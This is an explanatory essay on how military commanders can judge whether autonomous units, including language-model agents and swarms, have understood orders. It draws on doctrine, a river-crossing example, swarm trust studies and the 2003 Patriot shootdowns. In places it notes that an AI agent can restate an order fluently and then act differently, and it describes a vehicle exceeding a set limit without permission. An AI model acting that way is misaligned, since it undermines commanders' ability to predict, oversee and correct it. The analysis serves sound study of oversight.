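# A commander's confidence that autonomous units have understood their orders and will carry them out

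## How commanders delegate, and what changes with machines

An autonomous unit is a machine or group of machines that chooses its own actions while carrying out an assigned task. Uncrewed vehicles, drone swarms and software agents can all fit this description. A commander who sends one out needs grounds to believe both that it has understood what it must do, within what limits and why, and that it will accomplish the mission. One of these can be true without the other. A vehicle may understand its orders but run out of battery on the way, while another may reach its objective by a road the commander had put off limits.

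Armies have always had to consider whether soldiers understood their orders and would carry them out. Over the last two centuries, they have developed a way of commanding, a form of order and a set of checks to deal with this problem, all on the assumption that a human would receive the order.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026 the US Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command under a four-star officer. It is to have "service-like authorities", roughly the powers over equipment and careers that the Army or the Navy has, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Hegseth wants realistic exercises, and where possible combat, to show which autonomous systems deserve rapid expansion. The United States has 11 combatant commands, and the last addition was Space Command in 2019, according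 to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

In early December 2026 the Autonomous Warfare Command was still a plan. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November from Owen West and Max Strasiser, who lead the preparatory team, Project Agincourt. They aim for initial operational capability by 1 October 2027 and want the Pentagon to nominate a commander by 7 January. A new combatant command also needs a statute. Novelly reported in *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (2026) that senators on the Armed Services Committee had written the command into their version of the annual defence bill. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that by December its support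 looked weak.

The start-up funds are also uncertain because they depend on a reconciliation bill, a budget measure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. In October, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth's new autonomous command* (Myers, 2026) reported that the bill's passage was in doubt. A month later, Defense Daily's *Defense Watch* reported that Republican lawmakers expected it to stall. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress passes no law, the defense secretary can delegate the authorities he already has. Some version of the headquarters may therefore appear either way. The mission statement that Vincent quotes covers scale, cost and speed of adaptation, but does not address how a commander is to know that a machine has understood an order.

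Defense Daily reported that by late November the US Army had delivered nearly 1,500 "launched effects" to 11 divisions and three task forces. These are small uncrewed aircraft that soldiers release from other aircraft, vehicles or the ground. The Army's vice chief of staff also has instructions to set up a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command within the Army itself, according to Scanlon (2026), in *US Army to stand up command for unmanned and autonomous warfare*. The Army issues the equipment first, collects the techniques that soldiers invent for it, and then revises the manuals. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Army Rewrites Drone Doctrine Force-Wide as “Drone Dominance” Becomes Priority* describes this as a reversal of the usual sequence. For now, commanders have to give orders to machines using methods designed for human subordinates.

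### Mission command

Most Western armies say they delegate by mission command, in which the superior sets the aim and the limits, and the subordinate chooses the method. NATO has made it the command philosophy of the whole alliance, though the researchers Sjøgren and Nilsson write of "considerable differences" in how armies practise it (quoted in Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, *Meaningful Human Command*, 2026). The main American text is the US Army's *Mission Command* (2019), which an Army War College article, *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, treats as current doctrine.

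Commanders delegate because nobody at headquarters knows enough to make every important decision in a battle, or could make them all in time, and the subordinate on the spot often sees more. The US Army lists seven principles that make delegation work: competence, mutual trust, shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders, disciplined initiative and risk acceptance. Disciplined initiative means acting without new orders but in line with what the commander is trying to achieve.

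Commanders should give subordinates as much freedom as acceptable risk permits. The US Army lists training, trust, shared understanding and legal or ethical ambiguity among the factors that should affect how much they give. An air assault needs tight central control because many units must act together within minutes, whereas a pursuit goes better when subordinates use their initiative. However much authority commanders delegate, they remain responsible for what their subordinates do with it.

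The method is Prussian. After Napoleon beat the Prussian army at Jena in 1806 (the American manual gives 1809), reformers argued for decades over how to direct large armies across wide fronts. Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff from 1857, held that no plan is reliable much beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force, and that a commander who keeps intervening takes on other people's work until he can no longer do it all. He wanted orders to name the objective and the specific missions and leave out tactical detail. The German army wrote this method, *Auftragstaktik*, into its regulations of 1888. The approach required officers to act on the situation as they saw it, even if that meant breaking earlier instructions, and few people would give a machine that freedom without careful thought.

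### The parts of an order

An order's *task* is what the unit is to do. Its *purpose* is why, and should guide the unit when the task no longer fits events. A *constraint* is something the unit must or must not do, even when breaking it would help the task. *Commander's intent*, also part of the order, covers the operation as a whole. The Australian Defence Force defines it as a "clear and concise expression of the operation's purpose, method and end state" and regards mission command as impossible without it, according to Hepworth and colleagues. The US Army wants subordinates to understand the intent of both their own commander and the commander two levels above them.

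The American field regulations of 1905, which the US Army still quotes, told officers to include in an order whatever lay beyond the subordinate's own authority, "but nothing more", and to avoid detailed instructions where the situation might change before the order arrived. That advice is harder to apply to machines, because what an officer can safely leave out depends on what the recipient will supply unprompted.

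### The river example

Inside Unmanned Systems reports that since March 2025 the US Army's main operations manual has included an instruction to make contact with the enemy using "sensors, unmanned systems, or the smallest element possible", so that a machine meets the enemy before a soldier does. An invented case of this kind can illustrate the parts of an order. Twelve identical unarmed, uncrewed scouts watch a river crossing from 2200 to 0600 one night.

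| Part of the order | In the river example |
|---|---|
| Task | Watch the crossing from 2200 to 0600. Report any column of ten or more vehicles within five minutes. |
| Purpose | Warn a friendly battalion. |
| Constraints | Stay west of the river. Send no radio signals from 0100 to 0300. |
| Intent | Give the battalion warning of a move across the river (purpose) by watching from the west bank (method), so that at 0600 no column of that size has crossed without the battalion's knowledge (end state). |

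A sergeant would find nothing odd in this order. Two events that night make it hard.

At 0130 the scouts see a column. The task requires a report by 0135, but the constraint forbids radio until 0300. In those ninety minutes, a column moving at 20 kilometres an hour could travel 30 kilometres. The purpose favours reporting at once. By the definition above the constraint takes precedence, but the order doesn't explain the silence, and the reason matters. If a transmission would lead enemy artillery to the battalion, sending the warning could do more harm than the column. If the silence only keeps a frequency clear for somebody else, most commanders would want the warning. The scouts may also be able to report without violating the order, for example by sending one of them back with the message if the battalion is within reach on the west bank.

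In the other surprise, a column uses a ford to the north that no scout is watching. The constraints allow the scouts to move freely along the west bank, but their task is to watch the assigned crossing. If they do only that until 0600, they will have followed the order literally, and the battalion will have had no warning. Whether they could have done better depends on what their sensors picked up, which might have been distant engine noise or nothing, and on whether they can connect a noise in the north with the purpose of their mission. Sending a scout to look would also weaken the watch on the crossing, and the commander never discussed that trade-off.

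### Confirmation brief, backbrief and rehearsal

With human subordinates, a commander has three checks for finding such gaps beforehand. The definitions here come from *Rehearsal Types, Techniques, and Considerations*, a chapter of a US Army newsletter that follows the 1997 staff manual.

In a *confirmation brief*, the subordinate restates the commander's intent, the unit's task and purpose, and how its mission relates to those of its neighbours, immediately after receiving the order. The brief is meant to show whether the subordinate understood the order as the commander intended. If a scout leader says "ten or more tanks" instead of "ten or more vehicles", he or she has misheard, and the commander can correct the mistake in a few seconds.

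The *backbrief* comes later, once the subordinate has begun to plan, and covers how they intend to carry out the order. The commander uses it to look for problems in their own concept as well as the subordinate's. The radio silence problem should surface here, because a leader explaining how the scouts will report during the night has to say what they will do at 0100. The commander then notices that two instructions in the order can conflict.

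A *rehearsal* is a practice run of the plan or of its critical parts. The newsletter classes both briefs as rehearsals, though ordinary usage keeps them apart. When several units take part, a rehearsal is meant to show whether their plans fit together and achieve the higher commander's intent. Rehearsals range from a talk over the radio to a full-dress run with every soldier and system, with maps, sketches and terrain models in between. If possible, the full-dress run takes place on similar ground, at the same hour and in the same weather as the operation. It gives the most detailed understanding, but it takes the most time and is the most likely to attract the enemy's attention. It might show that the scouts' reports take seven minutes to reach the battalion, a delay that talking through the plan would not reveal.

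The order of the checks matters because faults become harder to fix as the operation approaches. According to the US Army's *Planning*, a hard question at a confirmation brief or backbrief is "inconvenient but fixable". At the rehearsal it is awkward, though headquarters can still issue an amendment, and once the operation has begun the problem is even harder to fix. The three checks provide evidence about a machine only if what it says or does beforehand is reliably related to what it will do later.

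### What a commander relies on

The briefs depend on a good deal that nobody says aloud. The commander and the scout leader have had much the same *training*, so the commander can often predict the leader's choice by imagining being in the leader's place. They share a *vocabulary*, so neither needs to spell out what "column" or "report" means. The commander knows the leader's *character*, including whether the leader is rash, freezes, or will admit to being lost. The US Army describes trust as something people build over time through shared experience, with few shortcuts. The leader is *liable to punishment* and has a career and a reputation to lose. The leader can also *ask questions* before the mission and often during it.

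A machine cannot be punished, so the prospect of a court martial cannot make a scout vehicle careful. A human subordinate answers to the commander for how they use delegated authority. When a machine takes the subordinate's place, nobody answers to the commander in this way, but the commander is still as responsible as before.

A machine also lacks the training that a commander and soldiers share. Engineers train some machines, but the commander has not been through that training and cannot use their own reactions as a guide. The nearest substitute for knowing a subordinate's character is a record of the machine's tests and past missions. This record can be better than any an officer has of a new lieutenant, since engineers can test a machine on thousands of simulated missions. But it can also become unreliable more easily, because a software update can change a machine's behavior more abruptly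 than a lieutenant's character changes.

Depending on their design, some machines accept only a few fixed commands and cannot ask questions, while others take orders in plain English and reply in it. Hepworth and colleagues mark several principles of mission command "Yes and No" for machines, because the answer depends on the machine's capabilities and its role alongside people. Mutual trust is the most disputed of these principles, since it requires something from both parties.

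### Four kinds of autonomous unit

For this purpose, the most useful way to sort autonomous units is by how they receive orders. Size, weapons and whether they fly or drive matter less.

A **scripted vehicle** follows waypoints, times, and if-then rules that a person has written in advance. A programmer reads the commander's order and decides what it implies, and the vehicle receives only the resulting script. For the river, the script might include a rule that sends a report when the count reaches ten and the time is outside 0100 to 0300. If the count reaches ten at 0130, the vehicle will store the report and send it later only if the programmer thought to include that instruction. The script leaves out the order's purpose, so the vehicle cannot recognize why the northern ford matters. The advantage is that anyone who can read the script can see what the vehicle will do in the cases the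 script covers.

A **planner given goals** receives the result the commander wants, a list of constraints, and a model of the available actions and their effects. It then searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal without breaking a constraint. This is closer to mission command, since the commander states the goal and the program works out how to reach it. But the program searches only among the actions in its model. At 0130 it will find no permissible way to report by radio within five minutes, and it will find the option of sending a scout back only if somebody listed carrying a message as an action. The wording of the goal matters just as much. The ford is irrelevant if the goal is "crossing watched", but if the goal is "battalion warned" and the ford is on the planner's map, posting a scout there before anything happens could help achieve it.

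A **learned policy** is a neural network or similar function that turns sensor readings into the next action. Engineers train it over very many trials, adjusting it towards behaviour that earns a high score. They therefore set most of the order months earlier, through the scoring, and on the night the commander can set only the inputs they provided, such as an area and a time window. The unit's behaviour at 0130 will depend on how the scoring weighed reporting late against breaking radio silence, and on whether any trial combined the two, so the commander has no explicit rule to look up. If the trials contained no radio silence at all, the commander may have no way to impose it except to switch off the transmitter.

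A **language-model agent** takes the order as text, so task, purpose, constraints and intent can all go in as the commander wrote them. A large language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of writing to continue a text plausibly, reads the order and calls on other software to move, look or transmit. It is the only one of the four that can give something like a confirmation brief in ordinary language, or ask why the radio must be silent. It may well raise the 0130 problem unprompted. But a good answer at 2100 may not predict good conduct at 0130, because a system can restate an order fluently and then do something else. The same order can also lead to different actions on different runs, which is rarely true of a script.

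Real units mix these designs. A language model may turn the commander's text into goals, a planner may turn the goals into a route, and a learned policy may steer the unit along it. The purpose of the order can be lost at any of these steps. For example, the language model may discuss the battalion's safety intelligently but pass the planner only "observe grid square until 0600".

A **swarm** is a way of grouping units, which can be of any of the four kinds. Its members coordinate by exchanging signals or watching one another, with no single controller directing each move. The commander addresses the group, and a rule inside it divides the work. That rule has to settle questions that don't arise with a single vehicle, such as which scout reports when all twelve see the same column. If they all report, the battalion gets twelve messages and may count twelve columns, but if each relies on another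 to report, it gets none. The river scouts' order to "send no radio signals" covers messages between scouts as well as messages home, so a swarm that coordinates by radio can't do so after 0100. For the next two hours, the twelve scouts on the bank operate separately, each acting on the last information it received from the others.

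## Confidence, trust and trustworthiness

The commander in the river example will hear nothing from the scouts from 0100 to 0300. Whether it is wise to send them anyway depends on how good they are, but the commander will decide based on an opinion of them, which may be quite wrong. In everyday speech, people use "trust" without distinguishing the scouts' actual ability from the commander's opinion of it.

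### Four terms

*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a unit. A commander shows trust through actions, such as leaving the foot patrol in camp because the scouts are on the bank. *Trustworthiness* is the unit's fitness for a given mission in given conditions, whatever anyone believes about it. *Confidence* is how strongly the commander believes the unit will succeed, and can be expressed as a number between 0 and 1. *Justified confidence* is confidence that matches the evidence for success.

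*Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) defines trust differently, as a person's confidence in the reliability of a system's conclusions and its ability to accomplish its tasks. This definition merges belief with the willingness to act on it. A commander has good reason to keep the two apart, because willingness also depends on the stakes. A commander who gives the scouts a 0.6 chance of success may still send them if they are cheap to replace and a patrol is watching the same crossing. Another who gives them a 0.95 chance may refuse because a single missed column could destroy the battalion.

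Much of the research on the subject starts from John Lee and Katrina See's *Trust in Automation* (2004). They treat trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person has something to lose. A person's attitude can differ from their behaviour. For example, an overworked operator may rely on a machine they distrust. According to the summary in *Exploring the Effects of Swarm Degradations on Trustworthiness Perceptions*, by Hamdan, Capiola and colleagues, Lee and See hold that people judge a machine by its performance (what it does and how well), its process (how it does it) and its purpose (why it does it).

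For the scouts, performance is their record of reporting columns on time, process is how they count vehicles, for example by heat or by engine noise, and purpose is what their designers built them for. A commander who knows only the record will struggle to predict how the scouts will do when conditions change, but one who also knows that they count by heat can guess that they will do worse among burning buildings.

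Justified confidence depends on the evidence the commander holds, so it can lag behind trustworthiness. If the scouts arrived yesterday and have completed three trials, the commander is entitled to only modest confidence in them, even if they are superb. Missions can also fail when confidence is justified, since a commander who is right to be 90% confident should still expect about one mission in ten to fail.

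### Good units, bad units and luck

Suppose the scouts have reported 95 of 100 columns correctly and on time in exercises on similar ground and in similar weather. The commander has seen the results and relies on the scouts alone. The commander's trust matches the scouts' trustworthiness, and the soldiers who would have spent the night on the bank can do something else.

Another commander has the same scouts, with the same record, but dislikes drones. This commander also sends a foot patrol to the bank and has the scouts report every fifteen minutes until 0100. The soldiers on patrol risk their lives to collect information the battalion would have had anyway, and the extra radio traffic may give the position away. This is under-trust, which means relying on a unit less than its trustworthiness warrants.

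In the reverse case, rain obscures the scouts' cameras, and on wet nights they detect only 40 columns in 100. The commander, who watched a demonstration on a dry afternoon, keeps the patrol in camp on a wet night. The battalion now depends on a warning that will fail more often than not. This over-trust can last for weeks if no column comes.

Luck is harder to spot. Suppose the scouts have taken "ten or more vehicles" to mean "ten or more tanks". At 2330 fourteen tanks approach the crossing, the scouts report them within four minutes, and the battalion is ready. If fourteen lorries full of infantry had come instead, the scouts would have reported nothing. Headquarters cannot tell this night from one on which the scouts understood the order. The commander will probably trust them more the next day, although they are no more trustworthy than before.

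### Splitting the commander's belief

The lucky night suggests that the commander should hold two beliefs separately, one about whether the unit understood its order and one about whether it will succeed. The law of total probability connects them:

P(success) = P(success | understood) × P(understood) + P(success | not understood) × P(not understood)

The vertical bar means "given that". Success here means accomplishing the task within the constraints, so scouts that break radio silence without authority have not succeeded, even if the battalion gets its warning. Suppose the commander thinks there is a 0.8 chance that the scouts have understood, and so a 0.2 chance that they have not. If they have, they succeed with probability 0.9. If they have not, they succeed by luck with probability 0.2. Then

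P(success) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.72 + 0.04 = 0.76.

The same numbers are easier to read as 100 missions:

| | Mission succeeds | Mission fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order understood | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Order not understood | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

Four of the 76 successes come from scouts that had misunderstood, so after a success the probability that the scouts understood is 72/76, or about 95%. That is well above 80%, but it isn't proof. After a failure the probability is 8/24, or about 33%. Failure doesn't prove misunderstanding either, since scouts that understood can still break down.

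A success is stronger evidence of understanding when it would have been harder to achieve without it. A unit can therefore complete many missions without giving its commander much more reason to think it understands its orders. On a night when no column comes, the scouts can succeed under almost any reading of the order, as long as they stay on the west bank and keep quiet when they should. If the chance of success without understanding is then 0.85 instead of 0.2, a success raises the commander's belief in understanding only from 80% to 0.72/(0.72 + 0.17), or about 81%. If the scouts read the order the same way every night, and the nights are otherwise independent, it takes 27 quiet successes to provide as much evidence as one success on a night that tested the order.

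The split also shows which improvement would help most. If the scouts understood every order but kept their present failure rate in carrying orders out, their overall success rate would rise from 76% to 90%. Eliminating those failures instead would raise it only to 84%, because the scouts would still misunderstand one order in five. A commander who sees only the overall figure cannot know that better batteries and sensors will not take this unit past 84%.

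All four inputs are invented, and treating "understood" as yes-or-no is a simplification, because a unit may grasp the task but miss its purpose. What would count as understanding and how it could be tested are separate questions. The formula requires only that the commander use a separate number for each belief.

### Calibration

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and how often things turn out as expected. If a commander states 0.8 confidence in success before each of 100 missions and about 80 succeed, the commander is well calibrated. Konaev and colleagues use the word for the match between a user's trust and the technology's capabilities, which is the same idea applied to reliance.

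A commander's confidence can be well calibrated and still be too coarse to guide a decision. Suppose the scouts succeed on 95% of clear nights and 57% of foggy ones, and half the nights are foggy. A commander who puts the chance of success at 76% every evening is perfectly calibrated over the year, but that estimate doesn't help in deciding whether to send a patrol tonight. It lacks what Lee and See call *resolution*, which is how finely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability. They also want trust to have *specificity*, so that it attaches to a particular function at a particular time and not to the machine as a whole.

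Operators who trust a system too much may fail to notice malfunctions or wrong outputs, as Hepworth and colleagues point out, while those who trust it too little leave capabilities unused and often add to their own workload. Much official writing focuses mainly on the second problem. King's College London's *Trusted autonomous systems in defence* (2021), for instance, describes trust in such systems among the armed forces as "currently underdeveloped" and discusses closing the gaps. Whether soldiers should trust a system more depends on how good it is, and low trust in a poor system is appropriate.

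Some influences on trust have nothing to do with the machine. Konaev and colleagues distinguish *dispositional* trust, a person's general tendency to trust automation, from *situational* trust and *learned* trust. They cite a survey of 18,000 adults in which 70% of respondents in China said they trusted AI, against 25% in the United States. But an earlier study of attitudes to robots found Americans the most positive, so a coalition can't predict much about how its officers will behave from either result. Still, two commanders with the same test results may start with very different levels of trust.

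*Trust of Humans in Supervisory Control of Swarm Robots*, by Nam, Li and colleagues, summarises earlier experiments in which operators' trust built up over periods of good performance and then dropped sharply when the machine failed. The river example shows the same pattern. If the scouts either understand this kind of order or do not, one success should raise the commander's confidence in the next mission from 0.76 to 0.86, and one failure should lower it to 0.43. A sharp drop after a failure can therefore be the correct response to evidence that something is wrong with how the unit interprets its orders.

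### Does mission command need mutual trust?

Mutual trust is one of the US Army's seven principles of mission command, and the "mutual" causes difficulty. Robert Bunker, who taught at the Army War College, examined the principles one by one in a 2020 paper for the Association of the US Army. Small Wars Journal's *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control* (2020) carries his abstract, in which mission command is "solely meant for human-to-human C2", that is, command and control. Viher (2020), reviewing the paper for a Croatian military journal, sets out his reasons. Put as premises, the argument runs:

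1. Mission command lets subordinates decide for themselves where the commander cannot supervise them, and this requires trust in both directions.
2. Such trust is partly an emotion, and people build it over time through shared experience.
3. Machines have no emotions, and no program can reproduce them.
4. A machine therefore cannot trust its commander, so the trust between them cannot be mutual.
5. Mission command in the full sense therefore cannot include machines.

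The steps follow from one another, so a critic has to reject a premise. The first is a more useful target than the third. A human subordinate's trust in the commander has practical effects. A lieutenant who expects support after an honest mistake will use initiative, while one who expects blame will wait for instructions or hide bad news. A scout vehicle that reports its own faults promptly does so because engineers built it to, and doesn't need faith in the commander's fairness. One could attack the third premise by claiming that some future machine will have feelings, and Bunker himself, according to Viher, allows that new technologies may change the picture, but that reply doesn't help a commander deciding whether to deploy scouts this year.

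Bunker is less severe about the other principles. He accepts that competence and risk acceptance can apply to machines, since an algorithm can calculate the odds of different outcomes. Machines can share an understanding in the logical sense but not the moral one. They can follow intent and orders and exercise disciplined initiative only in part, where the problem has a clear mathematical form. Their decisions become markedly worse than people's as the battlefield gets more complex.

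Hepworth and colleagues revised four of these verdicts upwards:

| Principle | Bunker (2020) | Hepworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual trust | No | No |
| Shared understanding | Partly | Yes, as "functional confidence" |
| Commander's intent | Partly | Yes |
| Mission orders | Partly | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Partly | Yes, within set bounds |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Competence | Yes | Not reassessed |

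They agree with Bunker that a machine cannot return trust, but argue that it may not have to. A commander can develop confidence in how a machine behaves within defined limits, and this one-way confidence "can possibly be sufficient", provided the machine is reliable and people keep oversight.

The supporting evidence is a fictional example in which an uncrewed ground vehicle carries an unconscious soldier to a field hospital. The commander has instructed it to put concealment ahead of speed and to request permission for any detour that would add more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the way round adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message, detects that it was not delivered, and takes the detour without permission. The commander approves the detour on hearing of it, and the soldier reaches surgery.

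A story like this can show that delegating to a machine makes sense as an idea, but it gives no evidence about how often a real vehicle would choose well. The paper presents the detour as reaffirming the vehicle's competence, but it is only one success, and the river arithmetic shows how little one success may prove. A vehicle with the crude rule "if the radio fails, carry on" would have done the same on that track, and might have carried on just as readily towards an enemy position.

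A third view, in the Australian Army's *From Tools to Teammates*, is that people already trust machines without getting anything in return. Aircrew hand parts of navigation to GPS and the autopilot every day. But this trust has a different basis from trust between soldiers, where integrity matters as much as competence and loyalty carries a sense of obligation. People judge a machine by its reliability, predictability and usefulness, and they are much less forgiving of its errors.

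The paper's example is a British Army exercise with a new digital system that showed where units were. Limited bandwidth left some friendly positions out of date. Officers began checking every location by radio, and the staff eventually abandoned the system and went back to paper maps. Australian officers described switching off similar systems when they did not work as promised. These reactions may be rational, because a wrong friendly position can get people killed. But they mean that one-way confidence may collapse at the first visible error, when a commander would have given a promising lieutenant another chance.

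All three sources agree that machines do not trust people back, so part of the dispute is about words. The rest is about how far confidence can extend beyond the conditions that justified it. An officer who knows a lieutenant to be honest and steady expects the same conduct in situations new to both of them, but a test record is a weaker guide to new situations. Hepworth and colleagues want their vehicle trained, evaluated and certified for its kind of mission, which makes one-way confidence reasonable within those limits. At the northern ford, which the river order never mentioned, the commander would be depending on something more like character, and Bunker's objection is stronger there.

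### The Defense Science Board's barriers

The Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts who advise the Pentagon, treated trust as a practical obstacle. Its *Summer Study on Autonomy* (2016) lists several barriers between people and autonomous systems.

One barrier to trust is that machines sense and reason in ways unlike ours. A scout that identifies lorries by engine vibration may be right for reasons no soldier nearby could check. Another is that a machine may lack awareness of its own condition or surroundings, as when a camera ices over without the software registering it.

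The board also lists low observability, predictability, directability and auditability, meaning that people may be unable to see what the machine is doing, foresee what it will do, redirect it, or reconstruct afterwards why it acted as it did. In the river example, the commander deliberately creates two of these problems by imposing radio silence from 0100 to 0300, when no one can observe or redirect the scouts. The commander therefore has to rely more on predicting what they will do. Konaev and colleagues give the example of a soldier driving in a convoy in which some lorries are uncrewed, who needs to know beforehand what the lorry behind will do at an obstacle. Engineers have to build in, from the start, a way for the driver to ask "what if?" and get an answer in the driver's own terms.

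The remaining barriers are a weak mutual understanding of common goals, poor interfaces between people and machines, and systems that learn. Learning is a barrier because a unit that keeps adjusting itself in the field gradually behaves less like the version engineers tested, so the commander's evidence about it goes out of date even if nobody modifies it.

Removing some of these barriers makes the scouts more trustworthy, as when a sensor can detect its own icing. Removing others, for example by making a screen clearer, may only make people trust the scouts more, which does harm if the scouts are bad at their job. To correct trust, a display has to show when a unit is doing badly as well as when it is doing well. Konaev and colleagues found that few US military research programmes on autonomy or AI directly study trust between people and machines. Most try to build trust into the system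 through features such as transparency and reliability. Konaev and colleagues consider this engineering necessary but also want research on people, because trust depends on the person too.

### How closely trust follows performance

Experiments with simulated swarms can test whether trust follows performance, because a swarm gives its operator plenty to look at but few clear signs of how well it is doing. In *Predicting Trust in Human Control of Swarms via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Nam, Walker and colleagues (2017) had people remotely steer a swarm on a search mission. The operators' trust ratings followed the swarm's appearance more closely than the number of targets it found. Above all, they followed how well the robots' headings lined up and how thinly the robots had spread out. Existing models had assumed that trust depends on how well robots perform.

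A follow-up by Nam and colleagues varied how much of the control was automated. Twenty paid participants from two Pittsburgh universities, none of whom had controlled a swarm before, supervised 32 simulated robots in a 200-by-200-metre area with 100 hidden targets. In manual mode, the participant chose the swarm's direction. In autonomous mode, a search algorithm set the direction and the participant only watched. In mixed mode, control could switch between the participant and the algorithm, and the system recommended a change when results were poor. Each participant completed three five-minute trials in each mode and rated their trust every 30 seconds on a scale from −10 to +10.

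| Mode | Average trust | Targets found | Average correlation of trust with current performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 5.1 | 74.3 | −0.08 |
| Mixed | 4.0 | 66.4 | −0.01 |
| Autonomous | 2.6 | 55.6 | 0.14 |

The highest correlation between trust and performance was 0.14, which means that performance accounted for only about 2% of the variation in trust. Trust tracked performance slightly better among participants who only watched than among those who steered, perhaps because the watchers had more attention to spare. This was unexpected, because earlier work on automation had found that people notice less as the machine does more.

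Trust matched performance better across modes, because people trusted most the mode that found the most. They may have sensed the overall results even though they missed the changes from minute to minute. The researchers prefer another explanation, that people disliked losing control. Within mixed mode, where participants could take over at any time, trust was about the same whether the person or the algorithm was steering (4.1 and 3.7, a difference that chance could explain). If poor results had caused the low trust in autonomous mode, trust should also have been lower when the algorithm steered in mixed mode. Hepworth and colleagues cite a related finding by Lushenko and Sparrow (2024) that US military cadets were more willing to deploy in teams where people directed the machines than in teams where machines directed the people.

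In the swarm study, participants' trust was lower when they stepped in to correct the swarm's heading, but this result deserves less weight than its very high statistical significance implies. The difference in manual mode was only 4.8 against 5.1 on a 20-point range. The test also treated more than a million time steps from 20 people as separate observations, and with that many observations almost any difference will appear highly significant.

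Hamdan and colleagues tested how robot failures affect people's trust in a swarm, using 23 members of the public and a simulated swarm of 256 robots. One minute into each three-minute search, between 5% and 50% of the robots failed. Participants could then change the swarm's direction once, and they earned ten cents for every target found. They rated the swarm's trustworthiness at 3.67 out of 5 when 5% of the robots failed and 3.09 when 50% did.

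The drop was in the expected direction but was not statistically significant. The pandemic had cut recruitment short, and the researchers judged the study too small to detect an effect of the size they saw. In an earlier experiment by Capiola and colleagues (2020), people watched recordings of damaged swarms without steering them, and became less willing to rely on a swarm as more robots failed. On the combined evidence, people probably notice heavy losses but respond to them weakly when they are also busy steering.

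Hamdan and colleagues also found that participants who rated the swarm as more trustworthy said they were more willing to rely on it (a correlation of 0.35). Neither answer was clearly related to how long they left the swarm alone before changing its course. An officer's stated trust in a unit may therefore be a poor guide to whether that officer will intervene.

Nam's group later tried to predict operators' trust. In *Models of Trust in Human Control of Swarms* (Nam, Walker and colleagues, 2020), a model that included the factors affecting trust cut prediction error by up to 40% compared with an existing model. Trust can thus follow a pattern even when it doesn't match performance, which gives designers something to correct.

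None of the swarm operators was a trained soldier on a real mission, and the most anyone stood to lose was a few dollars. Training might teach people to watch the right things, but it might also teach them to rely too much on the machine.

### The Patriot losses of 2003

The US Patriot air-defence system tracks objects by radar, classifies them, and can carry out much of an engagement automatically. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars like the battery's own. The next day an American F-16 pilot, warned that a radar had locked on to him, fired at what turned out to be a Patriot radar. On 2 April Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had mistaken for a ballistic missile,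 killing the pilot.

The British board of inquiry into the Tornado found several causes. The criteria for classifying an object as an anti-radiation missile were too broad for the threat in Iraq. The aircraft did not answer the battery's electronic request to identify itself, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery was working without its full communications, so it lacked wider information about what was in the air. The crew had trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The board thought that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it.

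A Defense Science Board task force that reported on Patriot in 2005 also found that operators had learned to trust the software in a largely automatic mode. That mode suits a heavy missile attack, when people would be too slow to respond. But in the Iraq war, Patriot units engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The task force judged eight of the nine engagements successful and the other probably successful.

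Those totals show how a system can deserve trust for one job and not for another. Suppose the software mislabels an aircraft as a missile on only one sortie in 10,000. Over 41,000 sorties, that would produce about four false missile reports alongside nine real ones, so nearly a third of the reported missiles would be friendly aircraft. A crew could be right that the system almost never misses a missile and still be badly wrong to fire whenever it reports one. This is a failure of what Lee and See call specificity, because the crews trusted the whole system when the evidence supported trusting only part of it.

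Over-trust is only part of the explanation. The crew had little time, the aircraft did not identify itself, and they had been trained to believe the system's label. The task force wanted changes to software, displays and training so that operators could be more involved. More involvement helps only if operators can check the label against other information, and the battery that fired on the Tornado lacked a full link to the air picture, which might have shown a British aircraft returning home.

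## What it means to have understood an order

An officer who says that a subordinate "understood" an order may mean only that the message arrived, or may mean that the subordinate will do the right thing when the plan fails at 0130, and these two claims need different evidence. The calculation for the river example put the chance that the scouts had understood their order at 0.8, which treated understanding as one thing that a unit either has or lacks.

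### Five senses of "understood"

To understand an order, a unit must at least have *received* it, meaning that the order in its memory is the one the commander sent. It can *restate* the order if it can put it in other words without changing the meaning, and it can *plan* from the order if it can work out how to carry it out. It can *adapt* if it chooses as the commander would when the plan fails. It can *ask* if it recognises when the order leaves open something that only the commander can settle.

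The two surprises in the river example test each of these differently:

| The scouts can... | A column arrives at 0130, during radio silence | A column uses the unwatched ford to the north |
|---|---|---|
| Receive | They hold both the five-minute rule and the silence, exactly as sent. | The order never mentions the ford, so perfect reception doesn't help. |
| Restate | They can explain that the battalion needs warning and that the radio stays off until 0300. | They can explain the purpose, perhaps without connecting it to the ford. |
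| Plan | Before leaving, they notice that the two instructions conflict after 0100 and prepare another way to carry a message. | They check the map for other ways over the river and allow for them. |
| Adapt | They keep the radio off and send one scout back with the warning, if the battalion is within reach. | They hear engines and send a scout north, if the commander would accept a thinner watch on the crossing. |
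| Ask | Before 0100, they ask whether the silence still holds if a column comes. | They ask whether the ford matters, while they can still use the radio. |

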